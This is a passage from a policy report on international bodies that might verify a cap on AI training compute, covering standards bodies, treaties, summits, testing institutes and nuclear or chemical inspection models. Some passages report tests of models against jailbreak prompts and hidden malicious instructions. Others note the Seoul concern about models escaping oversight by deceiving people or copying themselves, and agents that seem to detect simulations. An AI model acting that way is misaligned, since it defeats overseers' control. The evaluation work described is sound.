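Work on an ISO/IEC standard starts with a proposal. Two thirds of the committee's voting members must support it, and several countries must offer experts. The experts write a draft, the committee comments on it, and national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating committee members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process commonly takes about three years.

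The ITU's founding texts are its Constitution and Convention, and nearly every state is a member. Companies can also join its technical work. Its study groups write standards called Recommendations. For most technical texts, the ITU posts a finished draft for four weeks and approves it if nobody raises a substantial objection. It formally consults governments on texts that have consequences for regulation. The standards of all three organisations are voluntary until a government or a contract makes them compulsory.

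Existing standards bodies' work on AI has so far been about how developers manage risk and how well models perform. An ITU study group works on benchmarks for AI. Companies can hire auditors to certify that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risks, but not how many operations its chips have performed.

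A standard for verification would have to define where a run begins and ends, what each chip must log, and how a second laboratory could repeat the measurement. It would also have to state the method's error. If the approved method could understate a run by up to 20%, inspectors would have to investigate any run measured above 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to catch every breach of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap. Inspectors, chip designers and treaty lawyers would all need to know the error, and a standards committee could reasonably work it out.

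AI changes a lot in three years, although a rule for counting operations would go out of date more slowly than a test of what models can do. Political disagreement may be harder to avoid. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The ITU also has experience with compulsory reporting. Under its Radio Regulations, which are a treaty, governments must notify the ITU of radio frequencies they want to use if these could affect other countries. ITU staff check the filings and enter those that meet the rules in an international register. States have a strong reason to file, because registration protects their signals from interference by later users. They would get no comparable benefit from reporting AI training runs unless the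 agreement offered one, such as access to chips. The ITU's Constitution also leaves governments "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, so extending its model to AI would raise the problem of military data centres again.

The ITU's best-known AI activity is the AI for Good Global Summit, which it organises with over 50 UN partners and the Swiss government, according to IISD. In July 2026 the ITU added the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include the presidents of several countries and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. These members could supply much of the data a verifier would want, but the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

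Compute came up at a governance meeting during the 2025 summit. In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) called audit protocols "foundational" and said that governing compute becomes more important as models grow. They linked this to access to computing infrastructure, risk assessments and accountability, but did not propose a limit or a way to measure one. The statement is their own summary and is not binding.

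For AI, then, the ITU has the powers to convene and to set standards, and ISO and IEC have only the second.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe works under a 1949 statute. In September 2024 it opened for signature a separate AI convention that non-European states can also join. The convention requires every party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must have measures to identify, reduce, monitor and document risks and, where appropriate, to require tests before a system's first use. They must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

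The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply its principles or choose "other appropriate measures". The EU has chosen to apply the principles through its AI Act, and any power to inspect AI companies comes from that law, not from the convention.

Three exemptions in Article 3 matter for a cap. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

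The exemption for research is probably the most serious of the three. A frontier training run is research and development on a model that the public cannot yet use. In most cases, the convention would begin to apply only when the developer released the model, after the run was over. Parties must still exchange useful information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research, so one government might warn others about a dangerous result, but it would not have to tell them about a large run before it started.

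A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would monitor how the treaty works. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining and at intervals after that, in a format the Conference decides. The Conference can recommend how to interpret or apply the treaty, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that its recommendations are not legally binding. It has no inspectors and can only advise on settling disputes. Every party must set up or designate independent national bodies to check whether companies obey.

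Article 24 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty legally requires parties to report, while answering the OECD's questionnaire is voluntary. The reports would come from governments, however, and describe their laws and policies. The Conference of the Parties could ask for a list of large data centres when it designs the report format, but parties could reply that Article 24 requires only details of what they have done to carry out the treaty.

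The convention is not yet in force, so there is nothing to report. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The treaty would take effect three to four months after the last of these. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed but not ratified. China has not signed, and after entry into force it could join only if all the parties agreed to invite it.

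Adding inspections by amendment would require every party to accept the change. A separate protocol looks easier, since the treaty's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues and only willing states would need to join. The protocol would have to override the exemption for research, because otherwise inspections would begin only after training had finished.

### WAICO

Governments that want to give new tasks to an existing body can now also consider the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is new but already has a treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on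 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, bringing the total to at least 37. China ratified the agreement in November.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives much the same account. Neither mentions a duty to report training runs or admit inspectors, or a penalty for breaking rules. This is fairly strong evidence that WAICO has no power to enter members' data centres, because even an announcement that leaves out many details would probably mention such an unusual power.

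Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at the July discussion saw WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The speakers pointed out that it had no Western members and few African ones. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed a week later, which weakens the complaint about African membership but not the one about commitments.

WAICO's announced aims give it the power to convene meetings and perhaps a basis for later work on standards. It could in time become useful for verification, because its members include countries that the OECD's reports do not cover. If WAICO asked its members to declare large data centres, and China did so first, other governments would learn things they cannot easily learn from satellite images. The United States, which is not a member, would still want to check the declarations.

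### What reports are worth without checks

The main objection to building on these organisations is that unchecked reports prove very little. A company that has broken a rule can submit the same answers as one that has kept it. Participation is also voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can stay away. Readers who take the reports as proof of good conduct may be worse off than if they had no reports.

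Supporters reply that verification needs shared definitions and regular reporting first. Inspectors cannot count training runs until governments agree on what a training run is, and inspectors need a declared figure to compare with what they find. Bogen and colleagues make a more modest case for the Hiroshima reports, saying that public reporting can help companies converge on common terms, definitions and evaluations, and that filling in the form can help a company find gaps in its safeguards and decide who is responsible for them.

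Experience with other treaties supports part of this reply. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments file yearly figures on production and trade. In 2018, scientists sampling the air announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, although governments had reported almost no production. The official figures were wrong or incomplete, but because governments had filed them, the scientists could compare them with their own measurements and show the discrepancy.

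The comparison works only if reports contain figures that somebody else can measure. For AI, these might be the number of chips at a site, its electricity use, or the dates and size of a training run. The Hiroshima questionnaire asks mainly about policies and procedures, and reports under the European convention would mainly describe laws. Companies and governments could file such reports faithfully for ten years without practising the kind of reporting a cap would need. The reply is therefore a better argument for changing the questions than for keeping them.

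It is also uncertain whether extending an existing organisation is faster than creating a new one. The G7 and the OECD took 21 months to go from the start of the Hiroshima process to a voluntary questionnaire. The Council of Europe's convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. WAICO, a new organisation, went from proposal to signing ceremony in one year. The obligations in a text probably affect the timetable more than whether the organisation already exists, and a protocol with inspections might take as long to negotiate as a new agency.

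Membership limits the options further. China is outside the OECD and the European convention, and the United States is outside WAICO. Both belong to the ITU and take part in ISO and IEC. They could start by using these bodies to develop a common method for counting operations, without either having to accept a limit. A duty to report the results would need an agreement that both were willing to sign.

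## The view that summits and testing institutes work better

Supporters of summits and government testing institutes would not wait for the United States and China to sign a binding agreement. A host can pick a date, invite the governments and companies behind the most capable models, and announce whatever they are willing to do. Technical staff can begin work under powers their governments have already given them. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU said in Seoul that they wanted a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met six months later, and by then three of its members had finished a joint test. The Council of Europe's AI convention has moved much more slowly.

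Institutes can also get access that diplomats would struggle to get. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies had agreed to this voluntarily.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies in their own countries. They did not agree to limit or report training runs.

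The more durable results were technical. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test models and study their risks. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Britain also commissioned a review of the science from Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. This became the International AI Safety Report, with an interim edition in May 2024, a full one by nearly 100 experts in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The report assesses published research on what general-purpose AI can do, including its possible use in catastrophic attacks and the chance that people lose control of it, but does not recommend policies. Governments can use it to understand why a cap might be needed, but they can't use it to check whether another state is complying with one.

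At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety. Their ministers described the dangers more specifically than anyone had at Bletchley. In the statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they said a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to develop chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government said 27 nations backed the plan and called it the first agreement to develop shared thresholds of this kind. China was not one of the 27, although it had endorsed the Bletchley text six months earlier.

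France broadened the agenda again at the Paris summit in February 2025. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* describes this as a shift from security and risks to the economic and social aspects of AI. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. It would have been hard to redraft the statement to satisfy both governments. The statement also did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

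Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for the next one to put security risks at the top of its agenda. It also wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states. That aim is hard to combine with a cap that China would have to accept.

At India's summit in February 2026, the United States and China again backed the same text, the New Delhi Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later gave a total of 91. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists secure and trusted AI as one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside others covering subjects such as wider access to AI resources, economic growth and science. Daily Sabah found no concrete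 commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. The largest promises in New Delhi were financial. NewsX quoted India's IT minister as saying that the country had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure.

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". A cap on training would apply before anyone could use the model, so it does not fit easily under either priority. But the Swiss have deliberately left room for new subjects, so a government could propose discussing verification.

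Safety was the reason for the Bletchley summit, but by New Delhi it was one subject among several. Many governments probably preferred the later agendas, since they want more compute rather than limits on it. But the series also lost its main advantage over the UN, which was being a small group of leading developers, while the institute network has stayed small.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

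Sixteen companies made their own commitments in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government signed neither declaration at the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

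Each company promised that, before the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework for severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out what a framework must contain. The company has to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If it cannot do so, it must not develop or deploy the model. It also promises to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, including against theft by insiders.

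On paper this is stricter than anything governments accepted at the summits. But each company sets and checks its own thresholds. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, so it could comply by saying they are not. It may keep commercially sensitive details out of its public reports, though it should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government. Beijing would therefore see less of an American company's evidence than Washington would, and the reverse would be true for Zhipu.ai.

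*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul alone, so at least four signatories had not produced a framework that the study counted. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make them pause.

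The study's criteria require more than the Seoul text does, so a company that scored 35% has not necessarily broken two thirds of its promises. The study also grades what companies wrote, and a company with a weak document might behave better than one with a strong document. To check how a company behaves, somebody would have to compare its internal test results with its threshold, but the commitments give nobody the right to see those results.

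### The institute network

The idea for the network came from a statement of intent that leaders annexed to the Seoul Declaration. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Germany and Italy had backed the statement in Seoul but did not become separate members, and Kenya joined although it had not backed the statement.

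The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a forum for technical experts with four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members "intend" and "plan" to do these things, often only "as appropriate". The statement does not require developers to submit models or give members the right to inspect each other's data centres. Some members have legal powers at home, as the EU does under its AI Act, but they cannot transfer those powers to the network.

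In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a focus on the science of measurement, and connects that work to public trust and the adoption of AI. Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name is narrower, but it describes fairly well what the members had been doing together. It also makes the network look less like a future regulator, which may have helped keep all ten members in it.

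### Three laboratories, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it school mathematics problems from GSM8K and reading questions, some of them unanswerable, from SQuAD2.0. They knew these tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but wanted to find out what happens when several laboratories run the same test. The results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

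| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and the software that picked the final answer out of its text. If a model reaches the limit before it states an answer, for example, the software has nothing to mark as correct. After the teams aligned their methods, the American and Singaporean scores differed by 0.2 points.

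The reading scores differed for another reason. F1 combines precision, p, and recall, r:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the correct answer, and r is the share of words in the correct answer that the model supplied. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent time improving the instructions. The other two teams gave it basic instructions, and Singapore's team added four examples. The highest and lowest scores were 9.4 points apart, though no team had made a mistake. If an agreement had imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 80, Llama would have been subject to them based on the American laboratory's result but not the other two.

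### Other languages, and agents

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work outside English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy and breaches of copyright, or tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Human raters accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, according to Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where English did worse than several of them.

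An AI model also graded the responses, and it disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. Human raters had difficulties too. Even a perfectly translated request can be illegal in one country and legal in another. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

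In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which two agents attempted in nine languages. An agent could pass, for example, by refusing to commit fraud or by ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with human raters on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In a few cases an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

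Britain led a separate part of the exercise, which used two sets of hacking puzzles, 40 hard and 79 easier. Teams from Britain, the EU and Australia let two open models try each puzzle ten times and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the model's software tools made no significant difference. More randomness in the output made one model worse. That model also reached its text limit in about 81% of its failures on the hard puzzles, but doubling the limit barely helped. The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than any of the settings did.

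Test results also depend on the number of attempts. On the easier set, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time. A laboratory that tries once will probably report that the model can't do it. If the attempts are independent, a laboratory that tries ten times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Two honest laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can break into a system, unless they had agreed on the number of attempts and on what counts as success.

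The members have started to write such agreements down. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agree evaluators should state their objective, publish enough for others to repeat the work and report their uncertainty. Their first guidance document, finished in 2026, covers subjects including comparable settings, scoring and record-keeping, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Deciding what evaluators should share remains difficult. Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible but would withhold material such as test questions on chemical and biological weapons, because publishing the questions could help attackers and let developers train models on them.

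### Why this is measurement and not verification

The joint tests are good evidence that governments can develop a common method. The Singaporean and American teams nearly closed a 6.5-point gap in a few weeks, without a treaty. They could do this because they shared their code and logs and had the same model weights. A government suspected of breaking an agreement might refuse to share any of these. It might also hand over a weaker model than the one it was using, and nothing in the three exercises would detect the swap.

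Not every member ran the models, either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's documented role and found that the leaders of each exercise also ran the tests and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya and Canada have no documented test runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the lead institute ran them. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. An institute that only reads transcripts has to trust whoever produced them. This is acceptable among partners, but China could hardly accept transcripts from an American laboratory as proof that an American company was keeping its word.

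A more basic problem with verifying a cap on training compute is that test scores measure what a model can do rather than how many operations went into training it. Inspectors could not tell from GSM8K results whether a run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. The institutes' methods would be more useful for an agreement based on capability, such as a promise to stop when a model could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The institutes could also adapt the pilot to compute by having three of them estimate the size of the same training run from its logs and electricity use, then compare their answers with the true figure. None of the published exercises has tried this. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise of any kind after the one in July 2025, and the United States did not take part in that one.

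Of the six powers on the scale, the summits have the power to convene. The institute network can assess evidence and has begun to draft voluntary standards. Companies may send reports to individual institutes, but the network has no right to demand them.

### Hosts, promises and follow-up

The summit series has no founding treaty, permanent staff or fixed membership, so each host largely sets the agenda. The drawback is that a host need not continue earlier work. France was free to organise its summit around other subjects despite the Seoul plan for risk thresholds. Hosts can also ignore related work elsewhere. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention the UN's Scientific Panel or Global Dialogue, although governments had set up both the previous August.

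Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official preparing the Geneva summit, accepts that the system will be untidy. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) argues that AI is too broad for any one institution and compares it to engines, which societies govern through thousands of technical, legal and social norms. Rules for aircraft are more uniform across countries than rules for cars because aircraft cross borders more. The comparison is a sensible defence of having many forums, but a cap on training runs would need rules at least as uniform as those for aircraft, and somebody responsible for checking compliance.

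Critics also complain that everything the summits produce is voluntary. DFRLab criticised the New Delhi text for its lack of enforceable safety standards, but conceded that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding rules either. They aimed at practical results such as the British institute. Voluntary promises can also lead to law. California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for safety frameworks like those that companies first promised in Seoul. This is probably the best evidence that the summits are useful, although legislators had to turn the promise into a duty.

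Supporters of summits most want to improve the follow-up. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) drew on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, and found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Contributors wanted a few practical results and a credible way to follow them up, but not a universal treaty process. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop in May with more than 65 people, where participants asked for a public register of commitments that would list who was responsible for each one and the deadline. They also wanted a review between summits and some independent monitoring.

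A register would have made it obvious in 2025 that the Seoul thresholds were missing and which companies had not published a framework. Monitors would need access to internal records to tell whether a company had kept to its framework. Swiss officials told the workshop that they wanted to give the summit series more continuity and were considering how to institutionalize it. They also said that the United Arab Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting later summits. Unless governments agree in Geneva on who will maintain the register and pay for it, the next host could let it lapse.

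## The view that a new inspection agency is needed

None of the forums described so far has the right to enter a data centre. If two states agreed to cap their training runs, neither could ask an existing AI body to send inspectors to the other. People who want a new agency conclude that the treaty setting the cap should also create one, and that members should promise in advance to admit its inspectors.

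The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows what can happen when a treaty has no system of inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. Western governments learned its scale from defectors, the first of them in 1989. Even inspectors might have missed it. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol in 2001, its ambassador argued that a country that cheated could still hide work at undeclared sites.

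Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor and inspect developers, and share the benefits of AI among its members. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to need close attention, because frontier training takes so many chips. The chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Under the proposal, a state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

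Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an agency is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said verification was close to technically impossible, because advanced work may be secret, the technology spreads quickly and huge numbers of people use it. This is a good argument against tracking everyone who runs a model, but a weaker one against a cap on training, which still needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. Belfield accepts, however, that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for an agency.

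### The IAEA: accounting for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, using measures called safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

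A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement. It covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains. The state declares its material and the design of its plants. Plant operators record everything that enters or leaves, and periodically measure what they have. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras behind to reveal whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each area of a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

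M = (B + X − Y) − E

Here B is the opening stock, X is what came in, Y is what went out and E is the closing stock. Nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly, so M is rarely exactly zero. The IAEA judges M against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

In most proposals for AI, chips take the place of nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to the IAEA's accounting, and electricity monitoring to the samples inspectors take to find traces of nuclear work. In one way, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are whole objects with serial numbers. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sends away 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors find 113,500, then 1,500 are missing.

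Whether the missing chips matter depends on how much computing they could do. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 1,500 chips would need about 770 days of continuous work to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But if eight sites each lost that many, the 12,000 chips together could do it in under 100 days, so an agency would have to add up the losses across a whole country. It would also need to revise its significant quantity whenever chips became faster, whereas the figure for plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades.

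Inspectors would need to test only a random sample of the chips. If the operator had replaced the missing 1,500 with fakes, testing about 230 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

The comparison fails because cheating works differently with AI. Someone who wants to make a bomb has to take uranium or plutonium out of civilian use, but someone can switch a chip to a forbidden training run without moving it from its rack, so the count would still be correct. The equation fits model weights even less well. Stealing plutonium reduces the closing stock, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so M stays at zero.

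The early safeguards system also had a large gap, because it concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a voluntary supplement, the Model Additional Protocol. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* says it gives the agency more tools to verify that a state has no undeclared activities. States that accept it report on related work, such as making parts for centrifuges, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a declaration must now be both correct and complete. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed nuclear deal between the United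 States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections on two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such inspections would be much better at checking whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete.

An AI version of the protocol would require reports from chip factories, equipment sellers and power companies as well as data centres. It would also have to bind the strongest powers. Under the nuclear system, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at civilian sites they choose to offer. If an AI agency copied this exemption, it could inspect the states most able to break the cap only at sites they chose.

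### The OPCW: declarations and challenge inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer match for AI because it has to check a large private industry. Its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 193 members and sorts chemicals into three lists. The first includes nerve agents such as sarin. A state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of some plastics. Governments must declare each site that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year, and sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to routine inspection.

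Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. MIRI's draft agreement on AI would instead require unanimous approval from an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, so either country could block a challenge inspection of its own data centres.

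An AI treaty could base its thresholds on the number of chips at a site, as the chemical weapons treaty bases them on tonnage. For example, governments might declare every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips and open those with more than 10,000 to routine visits. Small users would be exempt, as small chemical plants are.

The OPCW's timetable for challenge inspections would work badly for AI. After inspectors arrive in the country, their hosts can take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. Chemicals may leave residues in pipes, but an AI operator could use that time to stop a training run, delete its logs and send the weights elsewhere. An AI agency would need seals, cameras or protected logs in place before anyone suspected a breach.

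The agency would also need to revise its rules more often. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its schedules in 2019, 22 years after it came into force. A new training method could make an AI rule obsolete in a small fraction of that time. MIRI's draft would let the head of the agency change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency, which is fast enough but gives one official a great deal of power.

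### The test ban's sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies mainly on instruments. Its monitoring network has 337 planned facilities: 170 seismic stations, 11 that pick up sound in the oceans, 60 that pick up very low sound in the air, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories. A centre in Vienna combines the readings and passes them to member states, which decide for themselves whether a test has taken place. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has announced.

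Here energy takes the place of "material". A nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the borders of the state responsible, and seismologists can usually distinguish it from an earthquake. A large data centre gives off heat and draws electricity, which satellites or grid records may reveal. These signals can show that chips are busy but not what they are doing. A sensor network for AI would therefore be better at finding undeclared sites than at proving that a site had broken the cap.

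### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the IAEA's methods would be useful with or without a similar agency for AI, and takes no position on whether the world needs one. Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in model development and compute. Krawec then considers how technically difficult each would be, whether several governments would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year.

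Krawec rates one IAEA tool, a database of public information, as highly feasible. Software gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels. A version for AI could add patents and shipping records for chips, and independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. It would miss unpublished information, but could help inspectors decide where to look.

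Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore, and AI developers already publish documents about the risks and abilities of new models. They could add summaries of the compute they use. The weakness, as with the OECD's reports, is that companies can stop whenever reporting becomes awkward.

The tool with a low rating is the inventory list, which nuclear plants must compile of all their material. For AI, this would be a confidential list of the chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. The list would be easy enough to write, but Krawec objects that no body has the power to demand it. The low rating is therefore weak evidence against a new agency, because founding one would remove that obstacle. A new agency would not solve the problem with the tools that measure radioactivity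 or nuclear material, which would need entirely different technology for AI.

Krawec also stresses that the IAEA compares what states report, what inspectors find and what others publish, so a false figure goes unnoticed only if it agrees with all three. The same principle would apply to AI, even where the IAEA's instruments are of no use.

### Inspections triggered by anomalies

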